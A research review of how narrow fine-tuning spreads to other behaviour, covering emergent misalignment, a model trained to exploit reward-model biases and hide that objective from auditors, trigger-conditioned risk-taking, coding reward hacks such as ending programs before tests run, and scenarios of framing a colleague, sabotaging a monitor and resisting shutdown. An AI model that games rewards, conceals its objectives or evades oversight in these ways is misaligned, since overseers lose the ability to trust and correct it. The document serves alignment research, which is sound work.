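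They also found that models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more. They take this as a sign that fine-tuning erodes earlier training in good behaviour, but acknowledge that these models might simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. A model that has lost some of its restraint would give worse answers on many subjects without having acquired a new aim.

Superficial features of the examples matter more than one would expect if the model were only inferring an intention. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the model's misalignment, and it remained well behaved through the second round of risky ones. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar without changing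 the moral content of the advice, the safe examples were much less effective, and the second round of risky advice could make the model misaligned again.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers a rival account, in which the network already contains a misaligned character and fine-tuning brings it out. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects talk of personas as too anthropomorphic, and argues that the way the original model represents the data can be used to predict how the effect spreads. In both theories, most of what produces the effect is present before the model is trained on the bad examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this. They used models' internal responses to test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, to predict how well aligned the answers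 to those questions would be afterwards.

### Old bird names and the nineteenth century

Fine-tuning on narrow examples can also spread traits other than malice. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as though it were living in the nineteenth century, even when the subject wasn't birds. The bird names were one of six such datasets in the paper, and the effects did not always return when the researchers repeated the training.

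A reader given a list of these names might also guess when it was compiled. By Bayes' rule, obsolete names are evidence for a nineteenth-century naturalist over a modern assistant, because the naturalist is much more likely to have used them. The model was trained on a good deal of nineteenth-century prose, so it can fill in the rest of the character. This would be abduction rather than induction, and it falls short of inferring an objective, because concluding that the year is 1860 would change many of the model's answers without giving it a particular goal.

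Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for more cases automatically. Their programs generated and revised datasets of about 150 prompts and answers, keeping those that looked like ordinary training data but produced a chosen behaviour in a small Qwen model. The search produced 6,575 datasets for eight behaviours, one of which was acting as though it were the nineteenth century. Of the datasets for that behaviour, 85% also had a statistically significant effect on all five other models they tried, so the bird-name result is unlikely to be a fluke. But because the programs selected datasets that worked, the total can't be used to estimate how often ordinary data would have such effects. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared on retraining.

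The team also asked machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose, from a list of eight, a behaviour that each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply infer what the examples imply, because an attentive expert should find it easier to identify a goal that is evident in the data.

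Some of these effects may have occurred only because fine-tuning removed the model's refusals. Two-thirds of the datasets in that study also made the model more likely to resist being shut down. Ye and colleagues think this happened because the fine-tuned models were more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often answered with a disclaimer or a stock refusal.

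### Sports teams and political beliefs

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (January 2026), Terry reported a test in which the predicted inference did not happen. He fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B on about 100 examples each, all of which asked for a favourite sports team. One copy was trained to always name a team from a coastal US state, the other a team from the American South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the southern one more conservative. He registered nine political questions in advance, with answers on a scale from 0 to 9.

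Both models changed in much the same way, with no clear political direction. They supported gun rights more than the original model did, and they also supported abortion. Both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, where the original gave it 5. Occasionally they rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original was almost certain to answer 9.

The models' explanations give little reason to think these ratings reflect beliefs. When asked to justify a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right, and sometimes replied that it should have answered 9. The coastal model was incoherent more often than the southern model.

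The two datasets differed only in the teams, so each works as a control for the other. The shift seen in both models must come from something the datasets share. Terry suggests a plausible cause, which is that both datasets taught Qwen to state personal opinions, something it normally denies having. He also says fine-tuning may have damaged the models and made their answers noisier. Without the second dataset, the coastal model's support for abortion might have looked like evidence that it had inferred a liberal outlook.

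This is a single small study with one model and one training run on each dataset, so it does not show that such inferences never happen. A favourite team is also weak evidence of a person's politics, because the probability of the examples is fairly similar for a liberal and a conservative, whereas old bird names are strong evidence of a particular period. Still, the result suggests that a change outside the training subject does not always mean the model has discovered a hidden rule.

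### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked inside Gemma 3 12B after training it on risky choices, hidden cities and unnamed functions. They used LoRA adapters, which leave the original weight matrix $W$ alone and add the product of two smaller matrices, $B$ and $A$. For an input $x$, the layer then computes

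$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx,$$

where $r$ is the rank of the adapter and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The added term can in principle be different for every input. Wang and colleagues compared it at 40 positions in two texts, one of them a training example and the other an account of the Battle of Trafalgar. It almost always lay along the same line. The adapter was therefore behaving much like a *steering vector*, a fixed vector $v$ added to the layer's output:

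$$h \approx Wx + v.$$

They then removed the adapter and added the vector alone, which often reproduced the new abilities. They also trained a vector from scratch, with similar success. For the model trained on safe choices, the vocabulary items closest to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. They hypothesize that the model already represents the concept, other parts of the network already use it, and fine-tuning just pushes the activations towards it.

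Bozoukov and colleagues extended this to insecure code and Make Me Say. Part of their result follows from the design, because a rank-1 adapter can only add multiples of a single vector. It is more informative that one direction was enough and that fixing its strength made little difference. The vectors for risk and insecure code had almost nothing in common, which counts against a general faculty of self-knowledge.

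A push towards risk would explain why a model both takes gambles and calls itself risk-seeking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* instead interprets the same experiment as a sign that models can detect something about their own altered state. The two interpretations predict different behaviour when "risk" is the wrong answer. If asked which lottery a cautious friend would prefer, a model that recognised its own leaning should answer correctly, but one crudely pushed towards risk might not.

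The steering account is weaker for the other tasks. For cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added their trained vectors only where the code name appeared, so the vectors did not push the whole conversation towards a concept. The obvious vector for turning a code name into London is the difference between the model's activations for the two names. This vector worked in early layers, but the trained vectors were quite different from it and varied across training runs. Adapters in every layer learned the training task but almost nothing that carried over to questions about the city or function, probably because they overfitted the training examples.

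In a further experiment, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger was present. It did this almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind but could not report the policy, and it answered questions about the trigger worse than the original model did. Surprisingly, a fixed vector could also produce this conditional behaviour, because other parts of the network responded to the trigger. A simple change to the weights can therefore have complicated effects, so the fact that a single vector installed a behaviour does not rule out a goal.

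For risky choices, the evidence favours the view that the examples pushed the model towards a concept it already had, rather than creating a new goal. The examples determined which concept that was. The random preference weights are harder to explain this way. Each attribute may be familiar, but the model had to learn five separate weights for each character, and Wang and colleagues did not test that case.

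### Pursuing a goal by new means

The CoinRun agents pursued a goal flexibly, though it was the wrong one, when they found their way through new levels. Most tests of the language models described here required much less. Schreiber and Goldstein scored completed sentences, and a model can write a violent sentence without planning to hurt anyone. The models with random preferences made new choices, but of the same kind as in training. Working backwards through a function uses a rule in a new way, but the model is not trying to bring about an outcome.

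Make Me Say has more promise, because the partner's replies vary and the model has to adjust. But Bozoukov and colleagues scored only the models' self-reports, and a model could name the secret word without being good at getting someone to say it. A stronger test would put the trained model in a different setting, such as a shared document or a quiz that it writes for its partner, and count how often the partner used the word. It would also need to compare the model with one trained on a different word, since some words come up in conversation anyway.

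## What happens when a model reads about an objective and practises only part of it?

A model that reads about a set of behaviours and then practises some of them often starts to show others from the set. In the best-known example, researchers described 52 supposed biases of reward models to a language model and trained it to exploit most of them. It also exploited five that were missing from its training examples. The model had read about those five too, so the examples may only have made it act on what it already knew, rather than infer a general goal.

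### A model that panders to reward models

Reward models sometimes give high scores to features that users do not want, and a language model can learn to supply those features. In early 2025 researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do this, so that teams of auditors could try to discover its objective. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* (2025), the model learned about 52 fictional reward model biases from synthetic documents. It then learned from chat transcripts to exploit 47 of them, and it also exploited the five that the transcripts left out.

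Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model with Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They first trained Llama on the original documents, which attribute the biases to an invented Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, Python code with camelCase variable names, and sports answers that ask which teams the user supports, and they penalise health advice that recommends seeing a doctor. The team calls this stage midtraining, although Llama had already learned to act as an assistant.

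The demonstrations came next. The team took prompts from a collection of chats and had the document-trained model answer each one six times. For four of the answers, a system prompt told the model to maximise its reward-model score, and its private planning opened with a sentence about exploiting the biases in the Oxford study. The other two answers had no such help. A classifier then scored each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by counting the biases $b$ that applied to the exchange and that the answer exploited:

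$$r(x,y) = \sum_b \mathbf{1}[b \text{ applies to } (x,y)]\;\mathbf{1}[y \text{ exploits } b].$$

The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest. They trained the model on these pairs with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the better answer in a pair more probable relative to the worse one. They discarded any data in which a held-out bias applied or appeared.

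In the third stage, Claude questioned the model over several turns to make it admit its objective. The team used DPO again, this time to favour answers that concealed the objective over answers that revealed it.

The documents describe 52 biases, but the demonstration split includes only 51, with 46 used for training and five held out. The missing one is probably the supposed tendency of reward models to penalise any admission that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour, since the third stage trains the model to exploit that bias.

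The team then tested five of the trained biases and all five held-out ones with 100 questions each. They wanted questions that would make exploitation obvious, such as a request for an authentic hummus recipe, where adding chocolate would be absurd. DPO increased exploitation of both the trained and the held-out biases, and the third stage did not undo this.

### The held-out biases were already in the documents

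Sheshadri and colleagues also tested biases that the model had not encountered before the test prompt. The three groups of biases differ in where the model could have learned about them.

| Biases | Described in the documents | Shown in the demonstrations | Described in the test prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 trained biases | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 held-out biases | Yes | No | No |
| Biases introduced at test time | No | No | Yes |

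The five held-out biases introduce the confound. They were absent from the demonstrations, but the documents had already described each one, as with the Charter clauses that never decided a case in the ledger lines.

A model that exploits a held-out bias is almost certainly recalling a description, because the biases are arbitrary. One of the original model's held-out biases was a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Nobody could infer that from examples of chocolate in recipes and camelCase in code. But the demonstrations could teach the model that the assistant in these chats behaves like the models in the documents. In the notation used earlier, the documents supply $p(y \mid x, c)$, the replies to expect from a reward-pleasing character $c$, and the demonstrations raise $p(c \mid x)$, the probability that this character is speaking.

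Sheshadri and colleagues tested the model after it had trained on the documents but before it had seen any demonstrations, so the later rise on held-out biases shows that the demonstrations added something. But they report no demonstrations-only version, which they could have made by training plain Llama on the same pairs. This version would complete the four-condition comparison needed to separate the effects of the documents and the demonstrations. It would also test a more mundane explanation. Several of the biases reward unrequested additions, such as film recommendations and reminders to vote. The demonstrations may have taught the model to add something to its answers, while the documents supplied ideas for what to add. This could raise the scores on held-out biases without any goal of pleasing reward models.

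The documents would indirectly influence even a model trained only on the demonstrations, because a model that had read the documents wrote the demonstrations. The test used 500 questions, but they covered only five held-out biases, which is a small sample of the ways a model could pander to a reward model.

The model's account of itself is weak evidence for the same reason. Before the third stage, an interviewer asked why it had given a probability both as a percentage and as odds. The model attributed this to biases in the reward models used to train it and mentioned the Oxford study. The documents contain this explanation, and the version trained only on them could also reveal the objective under questioning. The answer would be impressive if the model had learned only from examples, as it is when a model calls itself risk-seeking after training on lotteries. After the third stage, the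 rate at which the model revealed the objective fell to nearly zero.

### Copying good answers was not enough

The training method also affected whether the behaviour spread to biases the model had not practised. In a further test, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone. The model exploited the trained biases more than before, but it exploited the held-out ones less than the documents-only version did. DPO had spread the behaviour to the held-out biases with the same description and the same high-scoring answers.

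The team suggests that mistakes in the filter may explain this. Suppose one held-out bias calls for a reminder to phone the emergency services whenever a conversation concerns the law. If the classifier misses that a question about law schools falls under this bias, an answer without the reminder stays in the training data. Supervised fine-tuning lowers $-\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$, where $y^+$ is the high-scoring answer, so it teaches the model to reproduce that answer and leave out the reminder.

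DPO lowers a different loss, which also contains the low-scoring answer $y^-$:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. If neither answer contains the reminder, its absence does not distinguish them. But the answers differ in how many other biases they exploit, so the model can still learn from the contrast to exploit whatever biases apply.

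This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it by repairing the filter. If it is right, the demonstrations did include the held-out biases to some extent, in unmarked examples of the model ignoring them. Supervised fine-tuning also cannot always have this effect, since the original Haiku model went through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and still generalised to its held-out biases.

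### Traces of the documents inside the model

Researchers have also looked for the objective inside the original Haiku model by tracing how its *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, contributed to particular answers. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* reports that features related to the biases were active in all of the assistant's responses, whatever the subject. One such feature was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format, but on only one of them without that format. The tool that identified the features was trained on ordinary text and the synthetic documents, but not on chats. The concept taught in the documents therefore seems to have become attached to the role of assistant.

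Suppressing these features changed the model's behaviour. In one example, the model had just written a one-line poem and had about a 48% chance of adding a verse about the task, a held-out bias. Suppression reduced that chance to about 12%. In another, the model had listed some law schools. It then recommended calling 911, another held-out bias, in 42% of continuations and encouraged voting, a trained bias, in 56%. Suppression reduced these rates to 6% and 0%.

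The chocolate bias, which the model had practised, worked differently. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model answered "Chocolate" mostly through pathways that did not involve the bias features. Practice had apparently built a direct habit as well as strengthening the general tendency. Reversing the features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so they had some influence. The model had also practised the voting reminders, yet those depended on the features, and three chosen examples cannot establish how trained and held-out biases differ in general.

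In the Llama replication, one feature was active both on the documents and at the points where the model exploited biases, including adding needless decimal places and recommending films. Sheshadri and colleagues interpret this overlap as a sign of a common mechanism. This is weaker evidence, because they report when the feature was active but not what happened without it. In the original Llama, the feature already responded to a mixture of chemistry, technology and machine learning.

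### Biases that the model meets for the first time in the prompt

A stronger test uses biases that were in neither the documents nor the demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a preference, such as for bullet points or certain words. They then asked the model about another of the articles and checked whether its answer catered to that preference. In some versions the preference belonged to a reward model, and in others to someone such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician.

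The comparison between these versions is important because a model might use more bullet points after reading about them, regardless of who likes them. If $p_{\text{RM}}$ and $p_{\text{other}}$ are the rates at which the model caters to reward models and to others, the relevant quantity is the change in their difference over training:

$$\Delta = (p_{\text{RM}} - p_{\text{other}})_{\text{after}} - (p_{\text{RM}} - p_{\text{other}})_{\text{before}}.$$

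For the Haiku model, $\Delta$ was 11 percentage points. For Llama it was small, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

The Haiku result is better evidence of a general objective than the held-out biases are, because the model could not have produced it from a stored description of the particular bias. It had to combine new information about what a reward model scores highly with a tendency to produce whatever reward models score highly. Llama did this much less, although it had learned to exploit the held-out biases. It may have learned mainly to act on the biases it had read about. The two models also received different training after the documents, so the difference between them could come from the training method as well as the model.

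The test rules out that Haiku was recalling the specific bias, but it doesn't show that Haiku inferred its goal from examples alone, because the rest of what it had read could have influenced it. Its documents had already presented reward models as having strange preferences, and without a version that used only demonstrations, we can't tell how much that contributed.

### Reading about a chatbot before imitating it

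Imran and colleagues studied a simpler question in their GPT-4o experiment with the Axolotl chatbot, which favours words that begin with a vowel. They gave the model descriptions and examples of the same behaviour, and measured whether reading the descriptions made it learn the behaviour faster.

For each chatbot, the team wrote five questions and answers about its behaviour, expanded them automatically to 300, and checked that none contained an example of the behaviour. To make examples of Axolotl's behaviour, they described it to a language model without naming Axolotl, then asked the model 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They sorted the answers into seven groups by the share of words that began with a vowel, from 30–40% to more than 90%. They then trained GPT-4o on the 50 longest answers from each group in turn, without mentioning Axolotl or the instruction behind the answers.

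The model that had read the descriptions reached a share of one half in four rounds instead of seven. Its lead over the control became clear only at the fourth round, and GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference.

This result is weaker because the control received no fine-tuning before the first round, while the other model had trained on hundreds of questions and answers about chatbots. These texts were all of similar length, and Imran and colleagues noticed that training on them made the model favour short answers. They do not know whether this affected the results. A fairer control would have trained on an equal number of descriptions of chatbots with other habits. The experiment also covers only one behaviour, because the method needs one that can increase gradually, unlike answering in German or giving wrong answers.

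The model's statements about its identity do not clearly support the idea that it recognised Axolotl. After the first round it called itself Pangolin more often, although none of the examples were meant to show Pangolin's habit of answering in German. Its rate of naming Axolotl peaked early, after the second round, and was already falling when it began to imitate Axolotl better than the control did. In the other experiment, where the example replies were in the prompt, replies full of vowel words made GPT-4o less likely to name Axolotl than it was with no examples.

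Besides forgetting, another possible reason is that a model can use a description to learn a behaviour without being able to say whose behaviour it is. Either way, the main evidence is still the faster learning, and the weak control makes that result less certain than the others.

### Two ways a description could help

Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms, both of which operate inside the network without written reasoning. In *latent multi-hop reasoning*, the model infers a description from the examples ("these answers use vowel words") and then recalls which chatbot fits it. In the second, having read about only three chatbots makes their habits more prominent, which leaves fewer explanations to choose from.

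The alternative, *associative parameter space activation*, is the mechanism mentioned earlier that needs no chain of inference. A chatbot's name $c$ and its description $d_c$ have similar internal representations $\phi$, so that

$$\lVert \phi(c) - \phi(d_c) \rVert < \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$, and examples that activate the description also activate the name.

Both mechanisms require the model to have learned in pretraining how descriptions of a behaviour relate to examples of it. A model that reasons in steps should also be able to say which chatbot would *not* have produced the answers, or whether its own name is that of an amphibian, but association alone would not be enough to answer these questions. Imran and colleagues did not run such tests, so their results do not favour either mechanism.

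A model that identified as Axolotl might also adopt other habits it had read about, but the descriptions gave Axolotl only one habit. The experiment can therefore show whether reading a description speeds up learning through practice, but not whether practising one part of a description leads the model to adopt the rest.

### A described trait that nobody practised

*Shallow Beliefs* reports an experiment in which the model practised only part of what it read. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) that describe reward hackers as preferring to answer ethical questions in a consequentialist way, judging actions by their results. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the documents, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reward hack.

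The training tasks were coding problems with incorrect test cases, so the model was rewarded for tricks such as ending the program before any test could run. None of the tasks involved ethics. The researchers compared four models: the original, one that had only read the documents, one that had only learned the tricks, and one that had done both. Only the last gave consequentialist reasons substantially more often on a standard set of ethical questions.

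This is the clearest evidence here that practising one part of a description can bring out another. Neither the documents nor hacking had the effect alone, so it must come from the combination. The model learned the link between hacking and consequentialism from the documents, since the version that learned to hack without them never made the connection, and practising hacking then activated that link. The reward-model replication lacks the version needed to support the same conclusion.

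Either mechanism proposed by Imran and colleagues could explain this. The model might in effect infer that it is a reward hacker and therefore a consequentialist, or the documents might simply have linked the two concepts. The experiment used one base model and one set of coding tasks. Consequentialism is also a way of justifying answers, so the test does not show whether the model would pursue better outcomes when it had to act.

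### Learning about hacks from documents or from a prompt

Researchers can also use reward hacking to compare two ways of giving a model a description. They can put it in documents the model reads before reinforcement learning, or in the prompt it sees throughout that training.

An open replication of an Anthropic experiment tested this with two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models. In one version, the prompt explained three hacks and told the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt omitted the hacks, but the model had already trained on about 70,000 documents describing them. After this training, the models mentioned the specific hacks in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. The trained models almost never used the hacks without encouragement.

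All four models learned to hack when the prompt explained how. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned but neither GPT-OSS model did. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes tries, which is why reading about Pangolin helped LLaMA discover the reward for German. The GPT-OSS models may have known about the hacks but tried them too rarely for the reward to have any effect.

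The replication then measured unrelated misbehaviour, averaged over several tests. The smaller Olmo model averaged 4.0% when it had learned about the hacks from the prompt, and 12.8% and 10.0% in two runs when it had learned about them from documents. Much of this difference came from one scenario in which the model could frame a colleague for misconduct. It did so 18% of the time after learning from the prompt, and 65% and 39% of the time after learning from documents. The source made little difference for the larger model, whose averages were 6.4% with the prompt and 6.3% and 5.7% with documents.

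These figures cannot isolate the effect of the source, because the two versions started from different checkpoints and had different instruction training. The smaller Olmo model also became somewhat more misaligned when the researchers trained it on the documents and then on tasks that did not allow hacking. In addition, a model that hacks after being told in its prompt not to has practised disobedience as well as cheating, and the document version did not involve disobedience.

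Jose and Stastny's main experiment instead compares models that first read the documents presenting reward hacking as helpful for alignment with models that did not. The coding prompt hints at the hacks, and all the hacking models eventually hacked nearly 100% of the time. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without the documents, and from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs with them. A permutation test gives $p = 0.008$, the smallest value possible with so few runs. Part of the gap existed before reinforcement learning, when the document-trained models did worse in a scenario about sabotaging a monitoring system. But the difference remained when that scenario was excluded ($p = 0.016$).

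When the team put a similar message in the prompt during reinforcement learning, telling the model that hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, its misalignment stayed close to that of models that had never learned to hack. The document-trained model could repeat the same idea, defend it in debate, and rate its own hacks more favourably, but the idea protected against misalignment only when it was in the prompt. This may be because the prompt is present for every hack that training rewards, while the model may not draw on a document at that moment. It is still uncertain whether such prompts protect models, since the Olmo and GPT-OSS replication found no measurable benefit from them.

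*Shallow Beliefs* offers an explanation for why documents could spread consequentialism but could not stop misalignment from spreading. Llama had no strong prior link between hacking and consequentialism, so the documents could create one. But it had probably already learned to link hacking with bad behaviour in pretraining, from far more text than the documents contained. Reading more about hacking may even have strengthened that link. Jose and Stastny acknowledge that this is a simplification, because the documents were also meant to create a new link between hacking and being helpful. They also think that documents about the exact hacks in their coding tasks might have worked better than general ones.

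## What happens when descriptions and demonstrations are varied separately or set against each other?

Descriptions influence a model most when the demonstrations don't settle what the objective is. When the two conflict, the model usually follows the demonstrations, and a few of them can outweigh a lot of descriptive text. The evidence comes mainly from two projects, three years apart, that changed one kind of training text while holding the other fixed.

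### Telling a model to advise while showing it refusing

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conflicting demonstrations and descriptions. The 24 demonstrations covered 12 parts of the body and 12 everyday objects. The assistant refused to advise a user about an infected ear, starting its reply with "Sorry", but gave advice about a broken chair, starting with "Sure".

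The descriptions covered four other body parts and four other objects. According to them, AI assistants should answer questions about two of each and refuse questions about the other two. GPT-4 generated 200 wordings of each instruction. None included an example of an assistant answering a question, so they were strictly descriptions. A model that followed the pattern in the demonstrations would refuse to discuss any body part, while one that followed the descriptions would discuss two of these four.

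The researchers measured how far the descriptions changed the odds of "Sure" against "Sorry". Let $D$ be a model trained only on the demonstrations and $M$ a model trained on the descriptions as well. For a question about subject $x$, the *direction-adjusted effect* is

$$s_x\left[\log\frac{p_M(\text{Sure}\mid x)}{p_M(\text{Sorry}\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_D(\text{Sure}\mid x)}{p_D(\text{Sorry}\mid x)}\right],$$

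where $s_x$ is $+1$ if the descriptions recommend answering and $-1$ if they recommend refusing. A positive value means that the odds moved the way the descriptions recommended. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, and a change of one nat multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7.

Over 20 training runs the average effect was 0.58 nats, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. The model trained only on demonstrations typically gave "Sure" a probability of 1% when the question was about a body part. Multiplying those odds by $e^{0.58}$ gives

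$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times e^{0.58}\approx 0.0101\times 1.79\approx 0.0180,$$

and converting back to a probability gives $0.0180/1.0180$, or about 1.8%. Meinke and Evans put the result at 3%, but reaching 3% would take about 1.12 nats, and even the top of their interval yields only 2.5%. They already considered the effect too weak to have much practical consequence, and the corrected figure makes it weaker still. The same 0.58 nats would take a model from 50% to 64%, so a description could matter more where the demonstrations had left the model undecided.

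A second task tested larger models. The demonstrations were profiles of teachers, with men making up 80% of those from European countries and women 80% of those from African countries (or the reverse). Descriptions stated that nearly all teachers in some held-out country, such as Italy, were of the sex that this pattern made less likely. The descriptions' effect was 0.31 nats in the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.52 in the largest, which had over 400 times as many parameters. The effect was much larger in Llama-2 7B, at 1.46 nats, so model size explained surprisingly little of the variation.

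The effect did not depend entirely on matching words. When the descriptions used "men" and "women" but the profiles used "Male" and "Female", the effect on the largest GPT-3 model was still 0.35 nats. Meinke and Evans regard this as evidence of rudimentary reasoning. But "men" and "Male" are close in meaning, so an association between a country and a concept could produce a similar result. They also point out that both possible answers already appeared in the demonstrations. The descriptions only had to change how often the model gave each answer, which is easier than producing behaviour absent from the demonstrations.

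### Changing one ingredient at a time in Dispatch

Baines and colleagues could change the documents, the demonstrations, or both in their fictional shipping world, which allows a fuller comparison. Besides the Charter and profit versions described earlier, they midtrained control models on an equal amount of unrelated text. These controls received the demonstrations without either description, a comparison the reward-model replication lacked.

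For GLM-4.5-Air, each set of documents contained about 47.5 million tokens, and the model was trained on it four times. After ambiguous demonstrations, the control chose the Charter's crew in 37% of conflicts and the most profitable crew in 55%. The versions midtrained on the Charter and on profit made those choices in 90% and 92% of conflicts respectively, as reported earlier. Each set of documents therefore moved the model towards the policy it described.

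The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2%, with examples in which the two policies disagreed and the answer went against the documents. The Charter version's rate of choosing the Charter fell from 90% to 13%. The profit version's rate of choosing profit fell from 92% to 46%. (The paper's estimates of how many tokens these examples contain range from 45,000 to 180,000, so the number of examples is a safer measure.)

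The full results support a reversal only for the Charter version, although Baines and colleagues describe one in both directions. The profit version still chose profit slightly more often than the Charter, 46% to 38%. The table gives the percentage of conflicts in which each model chose the Charter's crew.

| Model and documents | Ambiguous examples only | 164 examples favour profit | 164 examples favour the Charter |
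|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, Charter | 90 | 13 | 92 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, neither | 37 | 5 | 77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, profit | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Charter | 75 | 5 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 27B, neither | 43 | 10 | 85 |
| Gemma 3 27B, profit | 12 | 3 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Charter | 65 | 9 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 12B, neither | 22 | 8 | 65 |
| Gemma 3 12B, profit | 12 | 3 | 67 |

The middle rows for each model compare documents with demonstrations. In Gemma 3 12B, Charter documents totaling 50 million tokens, counting repeats, raised the rate from 22% to 65%, and so did 164 unambiguous demonstrations without the documents. Demonstrations did better than documents in Gemma 3 27B (85% against 75%) but worse in GLM-4.5-Air (77% against 90%). In all three models, documents and demonstrations that agreed did better together than either did alone, though in GLM-4.5-Air adding the demonstrations raised the rate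 by only two points over documents alone.

Training on more text about the Charter did little to reduce the effect of conflicting examples. After the 164 profit examples, a version of GLM-4.5-Air trained on a billion tokens about the Charter, counting repeats, chose the Charter's crew 17% of the time, four points more than with 190 million tokens. Only GLM-4.5-Air's profit version clearly resisted conflicting examples. After the Charter examples, it chose profit 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on no documents. But it chose the Charter's crew 92% of the time when all 8,192 demonstrations favoured the Charter.

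The conflicting examples made the models sensitive to price rather than simply replacing one policy with another. In the test dockets, the Charter's crew cost about 1.5 times as much as the cheapest on average. When the team varied this premium, models trained on Charter documents and ambiguous demonstrations kept choosing the Charter's crew as it became more expensive. After the 164 profit examples, they chose it much less often as the premium grew.

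### Why 2% of the examples can outweigh the documents

The result is less strange than the 2% figure suggests. By Bayes' rule, as explained earlier, the 8,028 ambiguous examples leave an observer's odds on the Charter unchanged. Only the 164 conflicting examples change the odds, and all of them favour profit. Even if each were only twice as likely under profit as under the Charter, they would divide the odds by $2^{164}$, a number with 50 digits. An observer who started almost certain of the Charter would conclude that this clerk was after profit.

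On this view, the model gave up its earlier objective because every informative demonstration contradicted it, which is a reasonable way to learn. This is still a practical concern because real training data contain mistakes. If a developer relies on documents to establish what ambiguous examples mean, too many examples that clearly support the wrong interpretation could override the documents.

A balanced mixture is a harder test of this explanation. Baines and colleagues also trained GLM-4.5-Air on demonstrations of which 80% were ambiguous, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured profit. This mixture removed most of the benefit of midtraining on documents that described one consistent objective, whether that was the Charter or profit. If the model were only deciding between the two policies, the opposing examples would have roughly cancelled and the documents would still have determined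 the outcome. The model may instead have learned that clerks sometimes follow one policy and sometimes the other, which fits the data better than either policy alone.

### Models that still know the Charter

The 164 profit examples changed which crews the Charter version chose, but hardly changed how it answered questions. The researchers gave GLM-4.5-Air, with and without those examples, a multiple-choice quiz about the Charter's clauses and open questions about how it would pick a crew. They also asked how to break a tie between two equally qualified nurses, to see whether the fictional rules appeared in unrelated settings. Other questions set a rule against a saving, such as whether to give an order to a cheaper supplier or to the one next in line under a fairness policy. The two versions gave very similar results on all these questions, although when choosing crews, the version without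 the profit examples followed the Charter in 90% of conflicts and the version with them in 13%.

Perhaps the model had learned what a clerk should do but did not apply that role to itself. In the notation used earlier, $p(c \mid x)$ would be too low. The team tested this by adding a reminder to the prompt for versions of Gemma 3 27B, saying either that they were AI dispatchers or that they should follow the Charter. Neither reminder significantly increased how often the models followed the Charter. They followed it more often only when the prompt listed its rules.

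In another variation, the demonstrations included lines such as "AI dispatch clerk online", and some mentioned the Charter. This had no strong effect on Gemma 3 12B either. These results count against the explanation but do not rule it out, because a reminder in the prompt is a crude way to change what character a model adopts.

### Rules that were described but not practised

In every demonstration in this experiment, the Charter and profit disagreed, and the response followed the Charter. Five of the Charter's clauses were enough to get every example right. The remaining clauses, the weekly limit and the deferral tie-break, can therefore test whether practice on some rules helps a model follow others that it has only read about.

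With this much unambiguous practice, GLM-4.5-Air followed the five demonstrated clauses 98% of the time with or without the Charter documents. On dockets that depended on the two held-out clauses, which only the documents covered, the documents raised how often it followed them from 19% to 53%. In Gemma 3 27B, the rate rose from 26% to 37%.

These figures quantify the earlier worry about held-out cases. Practice on five clauses did not enable GLM-4.5-Air to work out the other two, so most of its success on them came from reading. Without the comparison model, someone might have attributed all 53% to the demonstrations and concluded that the model had understood the Charter's purpose from examples.

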